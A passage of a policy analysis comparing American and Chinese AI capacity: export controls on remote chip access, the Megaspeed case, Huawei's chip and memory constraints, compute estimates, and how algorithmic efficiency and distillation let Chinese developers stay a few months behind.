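If the 2,000 chips were already running for the developer when the rule came out, the Malaysian company has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS has less power over chips that have already left the supplier, so its main threat is to stop the company from getting more. The rule also makes claims about whether such earlier rentals were lawful, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

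A smaller contract could still go ahead. Renting 700 chips that are already in place would give the developer a TPP of about 11 million, and the operator would not need a license if it had no other Chinese customers. Renting 700 chips at each of three networked sites would exceed the threshold, but renting them at three truly separate sites might not. The developer could not avoid the rule by renting from an American cloud company in Malaysia. That company could bring in chips without the country license, but the limit on serving Chinese customers would still apply to it.

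The rule applies to overseas data centers, so it appears not to cover renting chips inside the United States. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access more generally.

The controls depend heavily on what the operator learns about its customers. It has to trace who owns them, and a customer that claims the recommender exemption could run other work on the same chips. In Malaysia, the license application at least gives officials a chance to ask questions. In a country such as Japan, where no general license requirement applies, officials may never learn of the sale unless the seller recognises that it needs a license.

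### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out chips for AI training, shows how slow enforcement can be. It was one of Nvidia's biggest customers and served Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. Before November 2026 that business could be legal, but American investigators suspected that some of the chips had physically gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

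ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives a timeline from a joint Commerce and Justice Department statement. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected the company with Singapore's police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore has also investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through its territory to Malaysia.

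Commerce could meanwhile have put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a list of foreign companies and people that suppliers may not sell to without a license. It did not do so until November 23, 2026, at least 22 months after opening its investigation and 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. By then the affair had become a scandal, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over ties to a former head of Megaspeed. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Nvidia reinstated Huang on the day of the listing.

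The listing covers Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Suppliers now need a license to sell them anything under BIS's jurisdiction, and officials will review applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the official notice cites a "significant risk" of diversion rather than actual diversion. BIS could therefore have acted without waiting for the outcome of the criminal case.

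Politics seems to have played a role in the delay, though a lack of staff or evidence may explain part of it. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and held up the listing for months while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for action. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these were the first additions to the Entity List since October 2025. That gap of more than a year suggests that the reluctance to list companies extended beyond Megaspeed.

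The case also suggests that the November rule may be hard to enforce. BIS depends on sellers to report what they know and on foreign governments to let its agents in. Here it had Nvidia's records and Singapore's help, but the listing still took until late 2026. The new rule requires similar checks on many more data centers, some of them in countries that profit from hosting Chinese customers.

### Bills in Congress in December 2026

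As of December 5, the November rule was still the newest chip rule on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website. But Congress was close to writing some controls into law, which would make it harder for a president to trade them away.

On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is meant to address smuggling by helping the government track chips after their sale. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

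Lawmakers had tried to add the same three bills in July, when Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The bills gained support in December, which *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) attributes to new criticism from both parties of Huang and of Nvidia's compliance with the export rules. As of December 9, the bills had not become law.

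## Chips: what China would need to match American computing power

In the spring of 2026, Chinese companies had access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, or roughly 14% of the world's supply. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022, and analysts use its speed as a unit, the H100-equivalent, to add up chips of different speeds. In 2026 alone, Nvidia will make about 23 million H100-equivalents, eight times what Chinese companies had built up over several years.

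Huawei, China's largest domestic supplier of AI chips, depends on other companies for fabrication, memory and assembly. Epoch AI analysed Huawei's plans and suppliers up to 2030 and found that memory is the tightest limit in 2026. By 2028 the weakness of the chips themselves will matter almost as much.

### Chip design and fabrication

The logic die is the part of an AI chip that does the calculations, a piece of silicon covered in transistors. Huawei designs its own logic dies, but the number of transistors that fit on each one depends on the factory that makes it. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes most of Huawei's.

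Chip factories print circuits by projecting patterned light onto a silicon wafer, and a shorter wavelength allows finer lines. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Only ASML makes these, and China cannot legally obtain them, according to *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra's (2025) testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of Anthropic. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints each fine layer in several passes. The extra passes take up machine time, so the factory finishes fewer wafers, and they increase the risk of spoiling the chips.

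SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half the 224 million that TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits. Epoch AI expects this gap to last through 2030, because Chinese companies will probably not have advanced lithography machines of their own before then.

The other problem is defects, which lower the yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the yield is about e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Larger dies therefore have lower yields. In Epoch AI's example, a factory that gets a 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone chip would get only 12% on an 800 mm² AI die.

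Huawei seems to have responded by shrinking its dies. The Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. At the defect rate in the example, this would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%, but smaller dies leave less silicon for computation. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the 950 has lower total processing performance than the 910C, and suspects that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, before it stopped supplying Huawei's front company, so the 910C may be weak evidence of what SMIC can do.

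SMIC appears able to make enough of the weaker dies. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer processes would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. About 20,000 wafers a month would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies a month.

### High-bandwidth memory

A language model writes its answer in small pieces, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each one. If the memory is slow, the logic die spends much of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) avoids this because thousands of short wires connect each stack of memory chips to the logic die.

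Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, they will depend on smuggling and on Chinese memory makers, mainly CXMT.

CXMT is only just starting to make HBM. According to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), the company decided to produce HBM3E, a recent generation, even though as little as 20% of its output was usable. Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) gives a yield of 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. At a 25% yield, CXMT needs almost three times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of working chips. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like the older HBM3. Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reported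 in late November that no Chinese maker was yet making HBM in volume.

The shortage has pushed up prices. Foreign HBM can cost Chinese buyers several times more through unofficial channels, and in September Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50%.

Huawei is rationing its faster memory by selling the Ascend 950 in two versions. The 950PR has slower memory, probably not HBM, and is meant for processing the user's request. This stage involves a lot of calculation for each byte fetched from memory, so slower memory slows it down less. The 950DT has faster memory and is meant for generating the answer and for training.

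Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how little of Huawei's output rests on Chinese HBM:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The research firm Futurum is more optimistic about China. Its *Escape Velocity* puts China's HBM gap at "one cycle, not one decade", since SK Hynix shipped HBM3E in volume in 2024 and CXMT plans the next generation, HBM4, for 2027. TweakTown reports that CXMT builds clean rooms in about 12 months, while its competitors take 21 to 24, and cites a forecast that it will end 2026 with capacity for 350,000 wafers of memory a month, nearly as much as America's Micron. But Futurum's comparison treats CXMT's HBM3E as equivalent to SK Hynix's, and the test results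 and yields reported in October suggest it is not.

### Packaging

Packaging means mounting logic dies and memory together on a base with very fine wiring. China is relatively strong here because foreign chip companies have outsourced assembly to firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades.

Huawei plans for its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to have four times the performance of the Ascend 950, but SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the gain therefore has to come from larger dies or from more dies in each package. Both are risky, since a larger die is more likely to have a defect, and a single failure in assembly can waste every die and memory stack in the package. TSMC is also making larger packages. Its largest in 2026 have 5.5 times the area of the largest die a lithography machine can print, and it plans to reach 14 times in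 2028.

Huawei's longer-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack logic dies on top of each other. Two layers of 5-nanometre-class transistors could match the density of a much finer process, but with more heat and lower yields. Huawei has begun with phone chips, where the method raised density by 54% in 2026. Large AI dies are much harder to stack. At the defect rate from the earlier example, about half of two-die stacks would work at the size of a phone chip, but only about 1% would work at 800 square millimetres, even if the bonding never failed.

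Huawei's first Ascend chip with stacked logic is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack denser dies made by TSMC. American export controls leave out most of the tools for bonding two layers, but they cover some of the tools Huawei would need to raise yields and add a third layer.

### Networks of weaker chips, and the software to run them

Huawei competes best when it sells whole systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips through a fast network, while Nvidia's NVL72 rack links 72. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD is due at the end of 2026 with 8,192 chips. On paper, it would be as fast as about 1,200 Nvidia B300 chips, or 17 racks.

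How much of that speed a developer gets depends on the network. In an NVL72, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at the same time. In a SuperPoD, data for a distant chip passes through several levels of switches, where congestion can delay it. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network but has not published how fast data gets across it.

The SuperPoD's design especially suits "mixture of experts" models, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many parts, called experts. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips leaves each chip with less to store and run, and the messages between chips are tiny. The SuperPoD could be much slower than its total computing power suggests for work that constantly moves large amounts of data between distant chips.

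Large systems also use more power and have more parts that can fail. A CloudMatrix 384 uses roughly four times as much electricity as a Blackwell-generation NVL72 but does less than twice as much computation.

Software determines how the work is divided among the chips and how long they sit idle. Nvidia's CUDA has had years of feedback from the leading AI companies. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less mature and harder to use. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but even with them DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performed about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, although the two chips' specifications are closer than that.

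The software gap may close sooner than the gaps in manufacturing. Export controls push Chinese developers onto Ascend chips, and each problem they report helps Huawei improve its CANN software. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, one of the claims Cunningham sets out to check in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If Meituan is right, Chinese hardware can already handle large training runs, at least for developers willing to put in the effort.

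### Electricity

Electricity is the one input in which China is far ahead. China added more than 400 gigawatts of net generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. Chhabra, whose employer campaigns for tighter chip controls, called this advantage "commanding". He also told senators that China keeps 80% to 100% more capacity than it needs, while American regional grids usually keep about 15% more.

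If each chip uses roughly two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, Huawei's 1.5 million chips from 2026 would need about three gigawatts, less than 1% of the generating capacity China added in 2024. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would need about 12 gigawatts, around a third of what the United States added that year, though many of those chips will go to other countries. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which do not run all the time, but the difference is still very large.

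Cheap and plentiful electricity lets Chinese companies use inefficient chips and switch on new data centers quickly, while American data centers may have to wait for a grid connection. The gap in running chips could therefore be smaller than the gap in purchased chips. But electricity alone is very unlikely to produce parity. Huawei will make about 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, so Nvidia's customers would have to leave some 96% of their new chips switched off for the two to match.

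### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

The table compares Huawei's 950DT with Nvidia's B300, using Epoch AI's figures. Huawei has not published a price, so the one in the table is an assumption.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 trillion | 13,500 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
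| Chips in one fast network | 384 (8,192 due in late 2026) | 72 |
| AI chips made in 2026, all models | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Combined compute, H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Nvidia's chip calculates almost seven times as fast as Huawei's but has only twice the memory bandwidth. For the same money, Huawei's chips provide less than a third as much computing power and about the same bandwidth. Bandwidth often matters most for running finished models, so a company that mainly does that could find Huawei's chip a reasonable purchase. The shortfall in computing power would matter more to a company that trains models.

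A widely quoted estimate says Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Anthropic cites it as evidence that the gap is widening. The figures come from the higher of McGuire's two scenarios, which deliberately assumes two million Huawei chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, more than any public estimate supported. In the median scenario, with half as many chips, Huawei produces under 3% as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

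Other estimates for 2026 are similar or lower:

- Epoch AI arrives at just under 4% by a different route, counting the memory available to Huawei. Even at the extremes of its confidence intervals the share is only 6%.
- The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose figures Hudson Institute testimony cites, expects Huawei to make 1% to 2% as much as the United States.
- Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts the share below 1%, but counts only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips.

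Several of these analysts support export controls, and a low figure helps their case. But Huawei itself admitted at its annual conference in September that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

At the same event, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters of a year. The Ascend 960DT is now due in early 2027, with 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, as reported in ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). McGuire's forecast for 2027 assumed that Huawei would make only 950s that year, so it may be too low. The effect could be small, however, because the 960DT should calculate about twice as fast as the 950DT but also has twice the memory of the full version of that chip. As long as memory is scarce, the same supply would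 be enough for only half as many chips, with about the same total compute.

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also leaves out other companies on both sides. Huawei makes about four fifths of China's AI chips, and Cambricon, Alibaba and others make the rest. Google and Amazon make large numbers of their own chips too.

### China's total compute from four sources

Chinese developers also use chips that China did not make. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up four sources, each with a 90% confidence range:

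| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Nearly half of it comes from about 1.5 million H20s, a chip Nvidia made for China with little computing power but fast memory. The H100-equivalent measures only computing power, so it understates how useful these chips are for running models.

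The figure for legal imports leaves out H200s because Chinese orders were still waiting for approval in April. McGuire considers a scenario in which China receives three million H200s in one year. Because an H200 calculates as fast as an H100, that would more than double China's compute. McGuire estimates that China could not make that much itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. Actual H200 sales may have been far smaller. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Nvidia's chief executive put the company's share of the Chinese market at zero.

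Estimates of smuggling differ more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch started with public allegations, which covered almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, most of them in the Megaspeed case and a criminal case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. As a check, it estimated Chinese dealers' sales from journalists' reports on the number of dealers and the size of their orders.

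The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Much depends on what share of smuggling is discovered. The researchers guessed about a quarter, but thought anything from 10% to 80% was plausible. Using their figure instead of ChinaTalk's would put China's total at about three million.

Rented capacity is China's largest source of computing power and the hardest to estimate. ChinaTalk counted known projects in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, including a large cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Malaysia, and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a wider range, from 670,000 to nine million H100-equivalents, because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. At the upper bound, China would have access to more than ten million H100-equivalents in total, and the American lead would be far smaller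 than most analysts think.

ChinaTalk also estimated demand, based on how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. That estimate came to 2.8 million too. The match is encouraging, but reaching it involved a lot of guesswork, and the supply estimate's author would be shocked if the figure were accurate to better than an order of magnitude.

American cloud companies own about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. On these estimates, the United States has roughly five or six times as much compute as China, a much smaller gap than the one in production. But over half of China's share is smuggled or rented, and the November 2026 rule on remote access could cut off the rented part. With only its own chips and legal imports, China would have about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and the American lead would be nearly 12 to one. That is close to the 11-fold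 lead Anthropic cites if the United States closes the gaps in its export controls.

### What would have to happen for parity, and when

Epoch AI's model of Huawei's output helps identify which problem China must solve first. It excludes foreign and lower-grade memory, and divides the remaining gap in computing power into how much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) each company has and how much compute it gets from each gigabyte.

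| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total gap | about 200 times | about 100 times |

China would first need the memory maker CXMT to produce far more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with yields close to SK Hynix's. Epoch AI assumes CXMT will increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even if it does, memory will limit Huawei slightly more in 2028 than the weakness of its chips.

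China would also need better chips. To make them, it would need either its own advanced lithography machines, which are unlikely before 2030, or stacked logic that works in large AI chips. Huawei plans its first AI chip with stacked logic for 2030 and hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031. TSMC aims to have a process of that class in production by 2029, and Nvidia can also stack its dies. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

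**Production has to grow at the same time.** Each stacked chip needs two or more working dies, and chips that do more calculation per gigabyte need more logic, so SMIC could run out of spare capacity. Packaging plants would also have to assemble large, expensive packages with few failures. Software can improve alongside the hardware, and China already has enough electricity.

Even if Chinese memory makers grew very quickly this decade, Huawei would still produce far less computing power than Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reports a projection that China will be able to process 1.41 million memory wafers a month by 2030. Epoch AI assumed a higher figure, two million, with 30% going to HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

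If Huawei made 15 million chips in 2030 and doubled its output every year, while Nvidia's output stayed at about 100 million, Huawei would pass Nvidia in yearly production in 2033. Nvidia's output will probably keep growing, which would push the date later, and parity in the total stock of chips would take longer still. The mid-2030s are therefore a plausible early date for parity based on Chinese chips, unless American growth stalls or a new technique makes advanced lithography much less important.

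Smuggling would not bring parity forward by much. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Parity before 2030 would almost certainly require the United States to let Chinese companies buy or rent its best chips in very large numbers.

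## Models: how Chinese developers stay close with less computing power

The United States has five or six times as much compute as China, and the gap between individual companies can be wider. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet most estimates put Chinese models only a few months behind. Part of the reason is that when compute at the frontier grows quickly, a developer with far less of it can be only a short time behind.

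### What a compute gap means in months

"Effective compute" is computing power adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are. Halving the computation an algorithm needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows g-fold a year and a rival always has 1/R as much. The rival will reach today's frontier level after t years, where g^t = R, so its lag is 12·ln(R)/ln(g) months.

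A value of about 10 for g is plausible. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page of research summaries, puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If better algorithms also triple each year what a chip can achieve, effective compute grows nine- to twelvefold a year.

| American lead in compute (R) | Lag if g = 5 | Lag if g = 10 | Lag if g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
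| 3 times | 8.2 months | 5.7 months | 4.4 months |
| 6 times | 13.4 months | 9.3 months | 7.2 months |
| 12 times | 18.5 months | 13.0 months | 10.0 months |

The three leads match projections by Rhodium Group, which expects a lead of six or seven times in 2027, or 12 times if Washington strictly enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access and stops licensing H200s. The lead could shrink to three times by 2030 if Washington instead lets Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers and China expands its chip production.

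This is only an illustration, because several of the formula's assumptions fail. Both g and R change over time. A country's total compute is a poor guide to what goes into its best model, since companies also use compute to serve customers and many developers share the supply. One number also cannot summarize the abilities of a model like Kimi K3, which was ahead at front-end code and far behind at hacking.

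The formula's most important false assumption is that both sides have equally good algorithms and learn nothing from each other. If a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute got three times as much out of each chip, the formula would give a lag of about six months instead of 12. But Epoch AI points out that a more efficient method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both adopt it and gain equally, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage.

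### Algorithms that save compute

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes several ways to save compute. One is a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the network for each token (a word or part of a word). V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, which takes roughly a thirtieth of the arithmetic that running the whole network would. Kimi K3 uses the same design on a larger scale. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, and uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time.

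Long texts require a lot of computing power because of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. In the standard design, doubling the length of a text quadruples this work. The model also has to store data about every earlier token in a memory called the KV cache. DeepSeek V4 reduces these demands with two kinds of layers. Some merge the entries for neighbouring tokens and then use only the most relevant merged entries. Others compress the entries much further and use all of them.

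With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much cache as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2. DeepSeek also stores the experts' weights as four-bit numbers to save memory. These savings are especially valuable in China, where fast memory is scarce. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a smaller model from September that compresses the cache further.

Other techniques reduce the computing power needed for training or make training less likely to fail. DeepSeek adopted Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights that reaches a good result in fewer steps. It also mathematically limited how much signals can grow as they pass from layer to layer, because an earlier version of the design had often made training unstable. Moonshot let the layers of K3 draw selectively on the output of earlier layers. It also reused the attention layout of one of its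 own models that has 1/58 as many parameters as K3. Testing a design at that size takes far less computing power than a failed run at full scale.

None of this proves that Chinese algorithms are better than American ones. DeepSeek's percentages compare V4 with an older DeepSeek model, and the leading American companies keep their methods secret. K3 is also a weaker example of efficiency than its scores suggest. scaling01 believes it is larger than Claude Opus 4.8, which it beat on many tests, and finds that it reasons less efficiently than American models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute, in sharp contrast with R1. The evidence that R1 saved compute is stronger. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about a tenth as many operations as training OpenAI's o1, though the figure for o1 is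 a guess.

Epoch AI doubts that developers with less compute, such as China's, will innovate faster. Developers find new algorithms by running experiments, which use most of their compute. Some advances, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, also save more compute at larger scales. Epoch AI grants that a company with few chips has more reason to try a risky design, while a company planning an enormous training run will prefer a proven one. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can use them too.

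### Published research and talent

Copying an idea usually takes fewer resources than finding it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and before its full details were public. Its version scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for the original. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method behind the reasoning model o1 even faster, in about two weeks.

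A developer that understood a new method immediately would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months. Developers that copy therefore lag by at least a few months, however many chips they have. They also still need trial and error. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open-weight models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

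Chinese companies have excellent researchers, as even Anthropic says, and Stimson's Neaher credited K3's success largely to talent, infrastructure and resources. But China probably does not have better talent overall than the United States. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI calculates that the American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Talent helps explain why Chinese developers can use other people's ideas so quickly, but it probably does not make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

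### The falling cost of matching an older model

A follower aims at a level of performance that someone has already reached, and the cost of reaching that level falls quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

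The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. At the initial rate, the same performance costs about a ninth of its original price after six months. A Chinese company half a year behind the frontier can therefore serve far more customers per chip than a company at the frontier, so the chip shortage constrains it less.

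These figures are for running models, so they do not show how fast training costs fall, and 13 is not a value for g. They also depend on pricing, since a company may charge a premium while it has no competition, or sell at a loss. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the yearly decline, which range from about threefold to a thousandfold depending on the test and the level of performance. The trend also gives China no special advantage, since both models in the example came from OpenAI.

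### How distillation works and how much it helps

Distillation favours the follower, because the leader has no better model to learn from. In its original form, distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next word. A company can do this with its own models. DeepSeek, for example, first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, and then trained V4 to match their probabilities on answers V4 had written itself.

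An outsider usually sees only a closed model's written answers, and trains the student model on the good ones. The outsider can also have the stronger model grade the student's own answers, then use those grades to train the student further.

Distillation requires little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or four billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. That would be only 0.3% as much text as DeepSeek used to pre-train V4 Pro, but MiniMax would have used it at a stage of training where good examples are valuable.

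DeepSeek's own experiment shows both the power of the method and its limits. The students were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | PhD-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
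| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the 7-billion-parameter student came close to its teacher on the easier mathematics test, but it fell 22 points short on the science test. A developer that judged the method by that mathematics test alone would greatly overestimate how well the method works.

From this and a few other cases, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, though probably not tenfold. A strong model also has to learn from its own trial and error, which requires practice tasks, software and chips that distillation does not supply.

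A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 stated that models distilled without permission do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Both claims can be right, because a distilled model may be weaker overall and still excel at something its developer worked on separately.

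### The accusations of 2026 and the autumn crackdown

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fudan University's account of the dispute. Two months later, the White House memorandum described distillation on an "industrial scale". In July, after K3 came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. DW reported that Beijing called the accusations baseless and the threats "technological bullying".

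Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. A provider can look for groups of accounts that send similar questions in bulk, but only the provider sees those records. Independent analysts can compare the words and phrases that different models tend to use. One such comparison suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's. A model can also pick up another's style by accident, from AI-written text on the web.

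The best evidence that Chinese developers widely train their models on American models' output comes from Chinese documents. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its report, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that the methods were increasingly sophisticated. Anthropic also quotes a Chinese state-owned outlet that called this practice, known as distillation, a "back door" on which the country's AI companies depend. This evidence does not establish what any particular company did or how much it gained.

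American companies tightened their defences against distillation in the autumn. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped letting users edit the history of a conversation, which had been one way to extract the model's reasoning, and separated its older and newer models more strictly. By mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation.

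The new safeguards seem to have had an effect. One of The Business Times' anonymous sources said they were partly why Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. The new rule on remote access came too late to explain much of that delay, but it could push the release into 2027. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also lists DeepSeek among the affected companies.

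In the meantime, Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it perform like a model three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, the crackdown may be pushing Chinese developers toward better algorithms.

It is too early to measure the full effect of the new safeguards. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in early December, but Moonshot probably did much of the work on that model before the safeguards existed. If distillation triples what a developer can do with a tenth of the frontier's compute, losing distillation completely would eventually lengthen the lag in the formula from about six months to 12.

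Distillation is only one way Chinese developers draw on American technology. tilmanr and Schaeffer also list smuggled chips, purchased practice tasks for training, espionage, researchers returning from abroad, and the use of American models as research assistants. They single out distillation because it may matter a lot and is comparatively easy to stop.

### Does a lead compound when AI does the research?

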